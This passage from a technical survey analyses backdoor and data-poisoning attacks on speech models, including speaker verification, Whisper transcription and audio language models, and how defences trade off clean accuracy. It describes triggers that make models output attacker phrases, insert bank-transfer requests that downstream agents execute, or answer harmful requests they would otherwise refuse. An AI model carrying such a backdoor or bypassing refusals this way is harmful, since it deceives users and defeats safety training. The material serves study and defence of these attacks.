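- ordinary impostors: 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.26, 0.31, 0.37, 0.42, 0.47, 0.56
- impostors with the trigger: 0.38, 0.45, 0.52, 0.54, 0.58, 0.62, 0.64, 0.66, 0.71, 0.77

| Threshold | Genuine users rejected | Ordinary impostors accepted | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 0.60 | 20% | 0% | 50% |
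| 0.65 | 40% | 0% | 30% |

The equal error rate is measured at one particular threshold, here 0.50, so it stays at 10% whatever threshold the system uses. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.65 cuts attack success from 80% to 30% but makes the system reject four times as many genuine users.

Damage to the embeddings can also reduce attack success. If poisoning moves the speakers' embeddings closer together and raises every ordinary impostor's score by 0.10, the false acceptance and false rejection rates then meet at a threshold of 0.56, where both are 20%. If the other scores stay the same, attack success falls from 80% to 60%. This effect could partly explain why the shared trigger failed on the x-vector network.

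Marras, Korus and colleagues (2022), in *Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification*, measured how the threshold affects an attack that involves no poisoning. They adjusted recordings until each one resembled as many people as possible. Moving from the equal-error-rate threshold to a stricter one, chosen to accept only 1% of ordinary impostors, raised the share of genuine users rejected from 11.3% to 23.2%. It reduced the attack's success from 96.7% to 69.5% against women and from 97.1% to 38.0% against men. The success of the same recordings before adjustment fell proportionally much more, from 32.3% to 2.4% against women and from 13.0% to 0.4% against men.

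Published attack success rates therefore depend on how each team set its threshold. *Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification* chooses the threshold that minimises the sum of false acceptances and false rejections, and the multi-target study uses the equal-error point. Guo and colleagues count any similarity above 0.75 as a success for all their models, even though score distributions may differ greatly between models. Their attack success rates and equal error rates may therefore come from different thresholds, and they don't report how many ordinary impostors would pass at 0.75.

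### Comparing verification with identification

The multi-target study comes closest to a direct comparison of speaker identification and verification, since it used the same 20-target attack for both. Poisoning lowered identification accuracy from 92.17% to 91.56%, which is 8% more errors, and raised the equal error rate in verification from 2.38% to 2.61%, a relative increase of 10%. Errors rose by a similar proportion in both tasks, but the attack was far less successful in verification. The difference between the two error increases means little because the tests used different speakers and recordings.

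The contrast is larger when many speakers share one trigger. In another of the team's identification tests, a single click was the trigger for 20 different targets. The model learned to output one of the 20, but not which one was intended, so attack success was only 5.1%. At a poisoning rate of 16.6%, accuracy fell to 91.13%, with 13% more errors. In the grouping study's verification tests, a shared trigger at a rate of 15% raised the equal error rate by 29% to 79% of its original value. However, that study used at most 10,000 training recordings, compared with about 124,000 in the identification test, and the smaller training set could account for much of the difference.

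Architecture alone doesn't explain the larger losses in verification. On VoxCeleb, the grouped triggers had a 45% success rate against the x-vector network and raised its equal error rate by 4.4 points. Xiong and colleagues attacked the same architecture in identification, with a success rate above 94% and clean accuracy close to that of the unpoisoned model.

The extra loss of accuracy probably comes from needing one trigger to match many voices by similarity alone. A system that learns how to compare embeddings can avoid it. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*, trained only the layers that decide whether two faces match. They froze the network that computes face embeddings, so the embeddings couldn't crowd together. With 3% of the training pairs poisoned, one person's face passed as other people's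 between 85% and 98% of the time on their main test set. Accuracy on ordinary pairs was between 93.2% and 94.4%, compared with 94.5% without poisoning.

The evidence so far supports a stronger trade-off for universal triggers in systems that compare voices by similarity, but not for verification in general. Kamel and colleagues note that research on audio poisoning lacks standard benchmarks and threat models, and no study has yet run the matched experiment that would settle the question.

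The design could borrow from Yun and colleagues, who planted a backdoor in a speech encoder once and tested its effect on nine tasks. Researchers would train four versions of one network on the same data: one unpoisoned, one with a trigger tied to one speaker, one with a trigger for each group, and one with a single trigger for everybody. The three poisoned versions would have the same number of altered recordings, and researchers would repeat the experiment at several poisoning rates and with several random starts. They would measure identification on new recordings of the training speakers, and verification on those speakers and on people absent from the training data. They would measure attack success on a single attempt, with thresholds set on untriggered speech.

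If the task itself makes the trade-off stronger, verification errors should rise faster than identification errors for the same gain in attack success, whichever trigger the attacker uses. If crowding is the cause, this gap should be largest when all speakers share one trigger and almost disappear when the trigger is tied to one speaker. Testing on both training speakers and new ones would show whether the model can still tell the training speakers apart but has lost the ability to separate new ones.

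## Transcription models and audio language models

The attacker can choose any sentence as the target in transcription, whereas in speaker verification the attacker has to match a voice that was absent from the training data. This free choice makes false activations easier to recognise than in tasks with a fixed list of answers, where ordinary mistakes can look the same. A transcription model without a backdoor will almost never turn a remark about the weather into "I am hacked", so if that phrase appears for speech without the trigger, the backdoor has fired.

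Clean performance and attack success are harder to measure for transcription models. Researchers replace clean accuracy with word error rate, which depends heavily on the kind of speech in the test set. They also have to decide how much of a transcript must match the attacker's goal for an attack to count as successful.

### How much of a transcript has to match

*You Are the Trigger* tests three attacks triggered by a particular person's voice and defines success differently for each. An attack that targets a fixed phrase succeeds if the whole transcript matches that phrase. An attack that adds a request for a bank transfer to the end of the transcript succeeds if the transcript contains the core of the request. An attack that reverses the meaning of a sentence is judged only on the words that should change.

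The last rule is necessary because a small edit can reverse the meaning of a sentence. If someone says "we can't approve this payment" and the model writes "we can approve this payment", only one word in five is wrong, so the word error rate is 20%. Requiring the whole altered sentence to match would be too strict, because an unrelated transcription error elsewhere in the sentence would make the attack count as a failure.

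Some attacks have no target sentence. Yun and colleagues wanted the trigger to make transcripts useless, so they measured their attack by word error rate on triggered speech. With a siren in the background, that rate was 98.4% for a model with the backdoor and 14.4% for one without.

Attack success also depends on the stage at which researchers measure it. In the bank-transfer experiment, a backdoored Whisper-medium model inserted the request into 93.2% of the target speaker's transcripts. The team then passed some of those transcripts to four language-model agents in a simulated bank, and the agents made the transfer in 47.9% to 82.3% of cases. Multiplying the two rates implies that the full attack, from speech to transfer, would work about 45% to 77% of the time.

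### Environmental sounds tied to phrases

In *Hidden in Plain Sound*, Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta (2024) found that a backdoor barely reduced a transcription model's clean accuracy. They fine-tuned Whisper Tiny, which has 39 million parameters, on spoken commands for a robot vehicle. Their five triggers were a finger snap, a car horn, a hydraulic lift, a forklift's reversing alarm sounding twice, and the same alarm sounding three times. They placed the trigger before or after a command and added a phrase such as "shut down" to the command's transcript. They trained five models for each combination of five triggers, five phrases and four poisoning rates, or 500 models in total.

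At a poisoning rate of 5%, or about 85 of 1,700 training recordings, attack success averaged around 90% when the trigger accompanied speech. It barely reached 60% when the sound of the hydraulic lift played without speech, perhaps because the sound resembled the industrial noise that the training data paired with empty transcripts. Word error rate on ordinary commands changed by less than 0.5 percentage points and sometimes improved.

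Bartolini and colleagues compared the poisoned models with a model fine-tuned on a clean version of the same data, which is a good baseline. Their test set was much weaker. Seven people recorded the same 100 commands, and the team set aside 70 of the 700 recordings for testing, so the model had trained on the same speakers and usually on the same commands spoken by other people. If the commands averaged ten words, the test set held about 700 words, and half a percentage point of word error rate is only three or four of them. But word error rates were only around 1%, so a rise of half a point would mean about 50% more errors.

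The attack also interferes little with transcription, because the trigger comes in a gap before or after the speech and the model still has to transcribe the command correctly. According to the argument about unused sounds, such a backdoor should reduce clean accuracy very little. But Bartolini and colleagues report word error rate only on their robot commands, so their results don't show whether the models got worse at transcribing other speech.

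### One person's voice as the trigger

*You Are the Trigger* tests the same models on speech from inside and outside the attacker's training data. It assumes the attacker controls fine-tuning, as a dishonest model provider or insider might, which is a stronger assumption than contributing a few bad recordings. The attacker first trains the model to distinguish speakers, then teaches it to write "I am hacked" whenever a particular person speaks. The attacker also includes correctly transcribed speech from other people, which is meant to preserve the model's normal behaviour.

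In the main experiment, the target was the actor Judi Dench. The team tested the attack on 190 recordings of her from sessions left out of training. They measured word error rate on LibriSpeech, which they had also used in training, and on two datasets they had not used, FLEURS (read sentences) and VoxPopuli (parliamentary speeches). The table gives percentages averaged over three runs, with standard deviations for attack success and false activation.

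| Model | Attack success | LibriSpeech, before and after | FLEURS, before and after | VoxPopuli, before and after | False activation on FLEURS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2 ± 14.3 | 3.46 / 4.15 | 6.69 / 13.24 | 12.48 / 16.21 | 0 |
| Parakeet | 97.0 ± 1.3 | 2.40 / 3.05 | 9.20 / 10.29 | 13.10 / 14.67 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4 ± 13.7 | 3.54 / 3.88 | 5.87 / 30.92 | 13.84 / 14.61 | 26.1 ± 25.4 |
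| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4 ± 5.4 | 5.75 / 1.87 | 9.90 / 26.32 | 12.88 / 10.44 | 19.5 ± 5.1 |

Parakeet is a transcription model from NVIDIA, and the two Qwen models are audio language models. On LibriSpeech, the attack seems to do almost no harm to clean accuracy, and even to improve it for the larger Qwen model. But on FLEURS, Whisper's word error rate roughly doubled and the smaller Qwen model's rose fivefold. Parakeet had the highest attack success and lost only 1.1 points on FLEURS, less than the 1.4-point standard deviation between its runs.

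Whisper's results varied widely between runs. The mean of 90.2% and standard deviation of 14.3 points over three runs imply that the attack worked on about 74% of Dench's recordings in the weakest run and on nearly all of them in the other two. When the team limited the audio to the frequencies of a telephone line, the mean fell to 53.2% and the standard deviation rose to 49.0 points, so one run must have been below 3% and another above 96%.

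The LibriSpeech figure for Whisper is also uncertain. Another table in the paper gives 3.3% for what appears to be the same experiment, which would mean no loss on that collection.

### Whether the backdoor causes the damage

Weaker attacks on Whisper-medium harmed ordinary transcription about as much as the stronger attack targeting Dench. When the team repeated the experiment with four other actors as targets, average attack success was only 49.9% to 67.7%, but word error rate on FLEURS still rose to between 12.2% and 13.3%. When the team left out the cloned speech that supplemented Dench's own recordings, attack success fell to 72.6%, while word error rate on FLEURS stayed at about 13.2%.

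Clean accuracy depended more on the training method than on the strength of the attack. In a comparison with the same total number of training steps, skipping the stage that teaches the model to distinguish speakers raised word error rate on LibriSpeech from 4.15% to 5.43%. Attack success was similar, at 84.9% without the stage and 83.5% with it.

The damage might come largely from fine-tuning rather than from the backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* compares its backdoored models with the original ones, so the losses include any that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on unpoisoned data would have caused.

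Ordinary fine-tuning can badly damage a model without much change in its LibriSpeech error rate. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 many times, without any backdoor, to stop it from inventing text during silence and noise. In one group of 30 fine-tuned models, 28 had a word error rate between 3.3% and 4.1% on LibriSpeech, compared with 3.5% for the original. On FLEURS recordings in 58 languages, the average character error rate was 30.5% for the original and between 38.1% and 68.0% for these 28 models.

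A publicly available Malay version of Whisper large-v2 is a more extreme case. According to Zolkepli, its word error rate on LibriSpeech is 3.5%, better than the original model's 4.5%. On the median FLEURS language, its character error rate is 105%, meaning it makes more errors than there are characters to transcribe, compared with 9.7% for the original.

These results come from many languages, but the low error rates in *You Are the Trigger* suggest that its FLEURS recordings were in English. Fine-tuning on English should do less harm to English transcription. Even so, the multilingual results make it plausible that much of Whisper's loss is unrelated to the backdoor.

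Forgetting may also explain why Parakeet lost so little. *Continual Learning for End-to-End ASR by Averaging Domain Experts* (2023) compared Whisper with a model from NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit, which also includes Parakeet. In ordinary fine-tuning, Whisper was more prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. The models and data differed from those in the backdoor experiments, so this is only a possible explanation.

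### When the phrase appears for the wrong people

Whisper and the Qwen models lost accuracy on FLEURS in different ways. If a model writes "I am hacked" for a recording of someone else, nearly every word of the transcript is wrong. Let *q* be the false activation rate and *w* the word error rate on the remaining recordings. For recordings of similar length,

$$\text{word error rate} \approx q + (1-q)\,w$$

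If the two Qwen models transcribed the remaining recordings as well as they did before the attack, the formula gives a rate of 30.5% for the smaller model and 27.4% for the larger one. The measured rates were 30.9% and 26.3%. False activations therefore account for almost all of the damage to both models. Whisper never wrote the phrase on FLEURS, so its extra errors were ordinary transcription mistakes.

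The difference matters to an attacker because an owner might attribute Whisper's extra mistakes to difficult audio, but would surely notice a model that answers a fifth of ordinary recordings with "I am hacked".

The backdoored Qwen models usually behaved normally on speech that resembled their training data. They wrote the phrase for 3.8% of recordings of other people in VoxCeleb2, the collection that also supplied the target's recordings, and for at most 0.3% of LibriSpeech recordings. The correctly transcribed speech in the attacker's training set came only from LibriSpeech and 16 VoxCeleb2 speakers, so training did not penalise the phrase on recordings like those in FLEURS. This may be why the models also wrote it for those recordings. The paper suggests two other causes: the text prompt that these models receive with the audio may dilute the backdoor, and fine-tuning may overwrite part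 of their earlier training.

The false activation rate also varied greatly between runs. For the smaller Qwen model on FLEURS, the standard deviation was almost as large as the average, so a single training run could have produced a rate far below or above that average.

The false activation rate can also rise when the test uses other speakers. For Whisper-medium with Dench as the target, it was 2.8% on the speakers whose voices were most similar to hers. With the actor Naomi Watts as the target, it was 10.9%. On Whisper-large, the attack with Dench as the target succeeded 99.5% of the time, and the false activation rate on the most similar voices was 7.2%.

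In a test of 16 speakers with Dench's accent, each of whom contributed 20 recordings, Whisper-large produced 22 false activations, an overall rate of 6.9%. All 22 came from two speakers, whose combined rate was 55%.

Yun and colleagues tried a beep followed by a bark as the trigger, to keep everyday sounds from activating their backdoor. Their model's word error rate was 81.9% with the sounds in that order, but 12.5% with the order reversed and 14.9% with the bark alone. Without any added sound, it was 11.4%.

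### Changing what a speaker meant

In another experiment, *You Are the Trigger* tests an attack meant to keep most of Dench's words but reverse their meaning by adding or removing "not". The attack worked on only 35.0% of the sentences it could have changed, with a standard deviation of 10.5 points over three runs. An unpoisoned Whisper-medium model made the same changes by accident 3.4% of the time.

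The team gives two reasons for the low success rate. First, reversing a sentence's meaning is harder than writing a fixed phrase, which only requires the model to recognise the speaker and give the same output every time. To reverse the meaning, the model must also transcribe the words, find the right verb and make a grammatical change that depends on what the person said. Second, the training signal is weak because only one or two tokens in each altered transcript differ from the correct one. The other tokens only train the model to transcribe normally, which it already does well.

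To compensate, the team gave those few tokens 50 times the usual weight in training. That may be one reason why this attack did more damage than the fixed phrase:

| Attack on Whisper-medium | Attack success | LibriSpeech | FLEURS | VoxPopuli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.5% | 6.7% | 12.5% |
| Fixed phrase | 90.2% | 4.2% | 13.2% | 16.2% |
| Reversed meaning | 35.0% | 6.3% | 19.7% | 20.4% |
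| Reversed meaning, without the speaker-recognition stage | 12.6% | 7.7% | 22.7% | 23.1% |

The last three columns are word error rates on ordinary speech. The weaker the attack, the greater the damage on every collection.

The model made the attacker's change in only 1.6% of other people's sentences, so the extra errors came mostly from worse transcription in general rather than stray negations. A likely reason is that reversing a sentence's meaning overlaps with ordinary transcription. A model can learn to write "I am hacked" for one speaker by abandoning transcription in that case, but to reverse meanings it has to use nearly everything it has learned about transcription and then add or omit a word. Training on such examples could easily affect how it transcribes other people.

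The request for a bank transfer behaved more like the fixed phrase. It was also the same for every sentence, and the model only had to add it at the end. The word error rate was about 4.2% on 500 LibriSpeech recordings. The team didn't test these models on FLEURS or VoxPopuli, so the damage outside the training data is unknown.

### Which part of an audio language model holds the backdoor

An audio language model has three main parts. An encoder turns sound into numerical features, a connector converts those features into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* reports experiments that poisoned these parts separately.

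The model combined a WavLM encoder with TinyLlama, a small language model. The trigger was a 0.22-second typewriter click. In the transcription attack, the poisoning rate was 5% and the target was a fixed sentence. In the emotion recognition attack, the rate was 7.5% and the target was "angry".

A single click was enough to attack emotion recognition but not transcription, because the model builds a transcript from the whole recording and one short sound affects only the part around it. Replacing the whole transcript required repeating the click every 0.75 to 1.5 seconds.

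The table gives results for transcription on LibriSpeech and emotion recognition on CREMA-D, a collection of acted speech. For the last three rows, the team took one of the three parts from a fully poisoned model and trained the other two on clean data.

| Part exposed to poisoned data | Transcription: attack success | Word error rate | Emotion: attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
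| None | – | 2.5% | – | 61.2% |
| All three | 99.2% | 2.1% | 93.7% | 64.2% |
| Encoder only | 95.9% | 2.4% | 90.1% | 62.2% |
| Connector only | 59.0% | 2.2% | 85.3% | 56.5% |
| Language model only | 0.0% | 1.1% | 57.1% | 56.8% |
| Encoder, reused | 0.0% | 1.8% | 63.5% | 67.4% |
| Connector, reused | 0.0% | 2.9% | 19.1% | 69.2% |
| Language model, reused | 0.0% | 2.5% | 17.2% | 53.1% |

Poisoning the encoder is almost enough on its own for the backdoor to work, but keeping it clean doesn't protect the system. When the encoder was clean and the other two parts were poisoned, attack success was still 91.0% on both tasks.

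Training the other parts on clean data removed the transcription backdoor completely but left much of the emotion backdoor in the encoder. According to the paper, this is because a recording has one correct transcript, which clean training restores, whereas the same voice could plausibly sound either afraid or angry. The 17% and 19% in the last two rows are weaker evidence of a surviving backdoor, because at the accuracies in this table, a model without a backdoor would mislabel about 6% to 9% of recordings as "angry" if its errors were spread evenly over the five wrong labels.

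None of this visibly raised word error rate. Across all ten component tests, including three more in which only one part stayed clean, word error rate averaged 2.0% in the six where the transcription backdoor worked and 2.1% in the four where it failed. When the team poisoned the whole system, word error rate was lower than in the unpoisoned model with each of four encoders. With Whisper's encoder, for example, it fell from 5.5% to 4.4%. Poisoning is unlikely to have improved transcription, so the baselines may have come from slightly worse training runs.

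These transcription experiments used LibriSpeech recordings for both training and testing. Testing only on LibriSpeech would also have made Whisper-medium's loss in *You Are the Trigger* look like only 0.7 points. The tables in *Where Do Backdoors Live?* also report clean performance only for the attacked task, although the same model estimates age and gender.

### When normal behaviour means refusing

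Audio language models can also follow spoken instructions, and developers train them to refuse harmful ones. In *Hidden in the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors that made three such models comply with harmful requests that had a particular acoustic property, the trigger. The paper defines "clean accuracy" as the share of harmful requests without the trigger that the model refuses, and attack success rate as the share of harmful requests with the trigger that the model answers.

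They trained the models on AudioSafe, their own collection of 2,000 harmful spoken requests, with a poisoning rate of 5%. They tested the models on AudioSafe and three public collections, including AdvBench. The figures below are averages over the three models.

| Trigger | AudioSafe: refused without trigger | AudioSafe: attack success | AdvBench: refused without trigger | AdvBench: attack success |
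|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 100% | 100% | 98.0% | 99.4% |
| Emotion | 99.3% | 100% | 98.4% | 98.0% |
| Background noise | 99.3% | 88.7% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Accent | 98.9% | 51.1% | 54.7% | 53.0% |
| Volume | 89.6% | 4.9% | 70.3% | 6.7% |

On AudioSafe, the accent trigger seems to be a moderately successful attack with almost no side effects. On two other public collections, however, the trigger made little difference, because the models with that backdoor had stopped refusing harmful requests reliably even without it. They answered 45.3% of requests without the trigger and 53.0% with it on AdvBench, and 45.0% and 52.0% on JailbreakBench.

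The volume trigger was even worse for the attacker. On AdvBench, the models answered 29.7% of untriggered requests but only 6.7% of triggered ones.

The table doesn't include unpoisoned models, but models trained with the strong triggers (speed, emotion or noise) refused at least 98% of untriggered requests on AdvBench, so poisoned training doesn't always damage refusals. The damage occurred with the two triggers that the models detected least well. Wrong labels did similar harm in keyword recognition when most of the ultrasonic tone was missing.

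Attack success depended on both the trigger and the poisoning rate. At a 3% poisoning rate, the emotion trigger succeeded more than 90% of the time on all three models. Success with the accent trigger rose more slowly, and at 5% poisoning it reached 79.8% on MiniCPM-o but only 38% to 43% on the two Qwen models. Success with the volume trigger stayed below 6.2% at every rate. Lin and colleagues don't report refusals of untriggered requests at the lower rates, so it is unclear whether less poisoning would have done less harm. They also mixed 1,000 ordinary conversations into the training data to preserve normal answers, but they report no test of how well the models still answered harmless questions.

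### How much the clean test set decides

Testing on a different task can reveal damage from a backdoor, as can testing on a different set of recordings. Yun and colleagues planted a backdoor in HuBERT, a self-supervised speech encoder, and then fine-tuned it for nine tasks. Word error rate on ordinary speech stayed at 11.4% whether the trigger was a siren or a dog's bark, but clean accuracy in speaker identification fell from 81.9% to 76.9% with the siren and to 70.2% with the bark.

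The contrast was much larger when the attack targeted the encoder's second transformer layer instead of the fourth. The attack on transcription was just as strong, with a word error rate of 98.2% on triggered speech and 11.7% on ordinary speech, but speaker identification accuracy on ordinary speech fell to 32.8%. Targeting the first layer gave almost the same result, so a single failed training run probably doesn't explain the drop. Speaker verification hardly changed, so the encoder still held some information about voices.

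In these studies, whether an attack appears to harm clean performance often depends on the choice of clean test. In the main experiment of *You Are the Trigger*, with Dench as the target, no model lost more than 0.7 points on LibriSpeech, while losses on FLEURS ranged from 1 to 25 points. Broader tests don't always show serious damage, though. Parakeet stayed close to its original accuracy on all three collections, and the speed and noise triggers barely affected refusals on AdvBench.

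The loss of clean accuracy in broader tests doesn't necessarily reflect a trade-off with attack success. Among the Whisper attacks, success ranged from 50% to 90% with almost the same loss of accuracy, and the attack that tried to reverse meanings did more damage despite succeeding less often. In the refusal experiments, the least effective triggers were the most damaging. Measuring the damage caused by the backdoor itself would require speech from outside the attacker's training data and a control model with the same fine-tuning but no poison. Bartolini and colleagues included this control but didn't test on outside speech, while *You Are the Trigger* used outside speech without a control.

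## What defences cost in clean accuracy

Attackers and model owners both want high clean accuracy, the attacker to avoid suspicion and the owner to keep the model useful. But the owner wants attack success close to zero. The dispute about trade-offs is therefore also about whether an owner can lower attack success without lowering clean accuracy.

An owner seldom knows whether a model has a backdoor. A defence that reduces clean accuracy does so even when the model is unpoisoned, but it helps only with recordings that contain a trigger. Losing five percentage points of accuracy might be acceptable during a constant attack, but it is a large loss to accept for protection against an attack that may never come.

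Owners can filter the audio before it reaches the model, refuse inputs that look suspicious, or repair the model.

### Filtering the audio

A filter can remove a trigger without reducing clean accuracy if the trigger lies in a part of the sound that the model doesn't need. Bartolini and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing high frequencies with a low-pass filter made ultrasonic triggers useless. Many newer triggers overlap with speech and are harder to separate from it.

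Xiong and colleagues tested four filters against their own all-pass trigger, which mainly delays frequencies near 4 kHz. Resampling to 8,000 samples per second discards everything above 4 kHz, and the low-pass filter cuts frequencies above 3.4 kHz. Phase jitter and random all-pass filtering disturb the timing of the sound. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then attack success on LibriSpeech, both in per cent.

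| Model | No filter | Low-pass | Resampling | Random all-pass | Phase jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 98.89 / 99.70 | 13.59 / 98.92 | 10.32 / 91.81 | 98.92 / 99.66 | 98.85 / 99.66 |
| x-vector | 99.56 / 98.71 | 13.39 / 96.82 | 9.98 / 78.40 | 99.56 / 98.75 | 99.56 / 98.65 |
| RawNet3 | 99.33 / 94.89 | 94.13 / 98.21 | 55.60 / 96.72 | 98.31 / 93.40 | 99.22 / 94.85 |

None of the filters was worth using. The low-pass filter made ECAPA-TDNN and the x-vector network nearly useless for ordinary speech and barely weakened the attack. With the same filter, RawNet3 kept most of its accuracy, but the attack on it succeeded more often. The two timing filters lowered clean accuracy by at most about one point and attack success by at most 1.5 points.

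The high attack success on the first two models may be misleading. After low-pass filtering, ECAPA-TDNN misidentified 86% of ordinary recordings, and Xiong and colleagues don't report how many of those it assigned to the target speaker. If filtering alone made the model identify recordings as the target speaker, attack success would stay high even with the trigger destroyed. RawNet3 misidentified only 5.87% of ordinary recordings after the same filter, so the trigger must account for nearly all of its 98.21% attack success.

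The low-pass filter may also have weakened frequencies above 3.4 kHz without removing them. That would explain why it harmed RawNet3 far less than resampling to 8 kHz did, even though resampling keeps frequencies up to 4 kHz. It would also help to explain how a trigger centred on 4 kHz survived the filter.

Xiong and colleagues could undo the trigger by applying the reverse of their own filter. The ECAPA-TDNN model then assigned only 0.10% of triggered recordings to the target speaker. An owner would need to know the trigger to do the same.

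Bartolini and colleagues tested a defence that removes everything except speech. It lowers the volume of a recording, cuts it into pieces of 512 or 1,024 samples (32 or 64 milliseconds), and uses a small network called Silero VAD to score how likely each piece is to contain speech. It then discards pieces that score below a threshold, joins the rest, restores the volume and passes the result to Whisper Tiny.

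Using the Silero voice activity detector to remove non-speech audio almost eliminated the backdoors triggered by a finger snap or a hydraulic lift. It worked less well when a car horn followed a spoken command, where attack success fell from about 90% to about 60%. Silero's score for each piece of audio depends on the pieces before it, so a short sound just after speech can be classified as speech.

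The defence also removed some real speech. Word error rate rose from 1% to as much as 9.5%, which is an average over several settings, so some may have been worse. The settings that Bartolini and colleagues recommend gave 4%, or roughly 28 wrong words instead of 7, based on the earlier estimate of about 700 words in the test set. With the filter, the whole system still ran faster than real time.

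Lin and colleagues used Silero VAD on three audio language models that they had trained to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The table gives attack success before and after filtering.

| Trigger | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | MiniCPM-o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background noise | 82.0% → 3.0% | 98.0% → 0.0% | 86.0% → 1.0% |
| Speed | 100% → 55.0% | 100% → 95.0% | 100% → 100% |
| Emotion | 100% → 35.0% | 100% → 97.9% | 100% → 96.0% |
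| Accent | 34.3% → 15.0% | 40.7% → 42.2% | 78.2% → 68.0% |

The filter removed the noise trigger from all three models but did little against triggers in the voice itself, except on Qwen2-Audio. For these four triggers, the models' refusal rate on harmful requests without a trigger never fell by more than five points. With the volume trigger, which hardly worked as an attack, filtering cut the rate from 92.8% to 68.0% on Qwen2-Audio and from 94.0% to 73.0% on MiniCPM-o. Lin and colleagues didn't measure whether filtering made the models worse at understanding ordinary questions.

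When the trigger is a particular person's voice, the owner can disguise every voice instead. *You Are the Trigger* tests two anonymisation methods. The McAdams method shifts the frequencies that give a voice its character but keeps its rhythm and intonation. ASR-BN transcribes the speech and generates a new recording in a different voice. With the actor Dev Patel as the target, attack success on Whisper-medium was 7.3% after the McAdams method and 0% after ASR-BN. The same attack started at 55.4% in the paper's fine-tuning tests.

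These results hold only for an attacker who doesn't expect the defence. When the team trained the backdoor with anonymised speech in mind, attack success on anonymised recordings ranged from 52.6% to 99.1%.

The paper doesn't give word error rates after anonymisation, so the effect of anonymisation on clean accuracy is unknown. ASR-BN passes on any mistakes in its transcription, and an owner who trusts that transcription could use it directly and skip the suspect model. Anonymisation is useless for speaker identification or verification, because it removes the information the model needs.

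### Refusing suspicious inputs

A detector rejects recordings that seem to contain a trigger, without changing the audio or the model. It lowers clean accuracy when it rejects clean recordings by mistake.

Many detectors build on STRIP, a method from image recognition. STRIP mixes the input with several unrelated clean examples and looks at how sure the model is of each answer. A clean "yes" mixed with other words should confuse the model, while a strong trigger keeps producing the target label whatever else is in the mixture. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to class *i* for mixture *n*, STRIP computes the average entropy over *N* mixtures:

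$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} p_{n,i}\,\log_2 p_{n,i}$$

With ten words, *H* runs from 0, when the model always gives one word all the probability, to about 3.3, when it gives every word equal probability. The owner measures *H* on clean recordings, chooses a threshold, and refuses any input whose *H* falls below it. On speech, STRIP may raise a false alarm when a clean "yes" is mixed with a louder "no", because the model may confidently answer "no", which gives low entropy even though the answer has changed.

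Xin and Lv (2026), in *SpeechGuard*, adapted STRIP to keyword recognisers by fixing the loudness of the added sound relative to the input. They first published the work in 2024 and posted it in July 2026. They tested a convolutional network and an LSTM with attention on ten spoken commands and on spoken digits, with three triggers: random noise, environmental noise and a 6 kHz pulse. (They call the pulse ultrasonic, although people can hear 6 kHz.) The averages over triggers and datasets are:

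| Clean recordings refused | Triggered recordings missed, convolutional network | Triggered recordings missed, LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 8.9% |
| 2% | 0.3% | 7.5% |
| 5% | 0.2% | 6.0% |

For the convolutional network, rejecting 1% of clean recordings was enough to detect almost every trigger. For the LSTM, rejecting five times as many improved detection by only about three points.

SpeechGuard tries to clean the recordings it flags so that the user still gets an answer. A second network divides the sound into small cells of time and frequency and predicts a mask that keeps the cells where speech is stronger than the trigger and silences the rest. On triggered recordings, the mask cut attack success from at least 98% to between 0.4% and 9.4%. To measure the harm to wrongly flagged speech, Xin and Lv cleaned 1,000 ordinary recordings. The table gives the loss of clean accuracy in percentage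 points.

| Trigger the mask was trained to remove | Commands, convolutional | Commands, LSTM | Digits, convolutional | Digits, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 36.46 | 31.75 | 14.10 | 28.38 |
| Environmental noise | 10.59 | 7.76 | 9.05 | 5.90 |
| 6 kHz pulse | 3.25 | 0.63 | 9.05 | 7.00 |

Random noise covers the whole spectrum, so a mask that removes it also removes much of the speech. The paper reports that losses in clean accuracy for the other two triggers stayed within 10%, but one of those losses was 10.59 points.

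Even these losses are smaller than the loss from refusing flagged commands. Suppose the detector flags 5% of clean commands and those commands are typical. Cleaning them with the environmental-noise mask would lower the convolutional network's overall accuracy by 5% of 10.59 points, or about half a point, while refusing them would lower it by nearly five points.

However, an owner might struggle to train the mask. Xin and Lv calculate the correct mask by comparing triggered recordings with clean ones, usually of the same word. An owner who has just caught a triggered recording has no clean copy of it and doesn't know which word it contains unless someone listens to it.

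### Testing whether the answer changes

STRIP depends on the trigger surviving when other speech is mixed in. Some triggers, including changes to the voice or to the echo of a room, don't survive this. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a second test for these, based on the observation that such triggers often stop working after a mild disturbance that wouldn't change a model's answer to ordinary speech.

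STEP needs only the model's final answers, not their probabilities. It mixes the input with other speech at three strengths, five times each, and records how often the answer changes. It then applies 11 mild disturbances, including noise, echo, a low-pass filter and a change of speed, and records which ones change the answer. For a clean recording, the answer should change often in the first test and rarely in the second, while a triggered recording should give the opposite result in at least one of the tests.

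The owner trains one detector for each test, using clean recordings only, and combines their scores. The score that varies less on clean speech gets more weight. If σ² is the variance of a test's scores on clean recordings, the weight of the mixing test is

$$\beta = \frac{1/\sigma^2_{\text{mix}}}{1/\sigma^2_{\text{mix}} + 1/\sigma^2_{\text{mild}}}$$

Wang and colleagues tested seven attacks on an x-vector network that identified 251 LibriSpeech speakers. The figures are equal error rates for detection, measured where the share of clean recordings rejected equals the share of triggered recordings missed.

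| Trigger | STRIP | STEP |
|---|---|---|
| Sine tone | 0.77% | 0.51% |
| Ultrasonic tone | 0.52% | 0.06% |
| Environmental sound | 0.12% | 0.31% |
| Pitch masking | 14.51% | 8.47% |
| Audio effects | 18.97% | 8.13% |
| Emotional tone | 29.67% | 6.78% |
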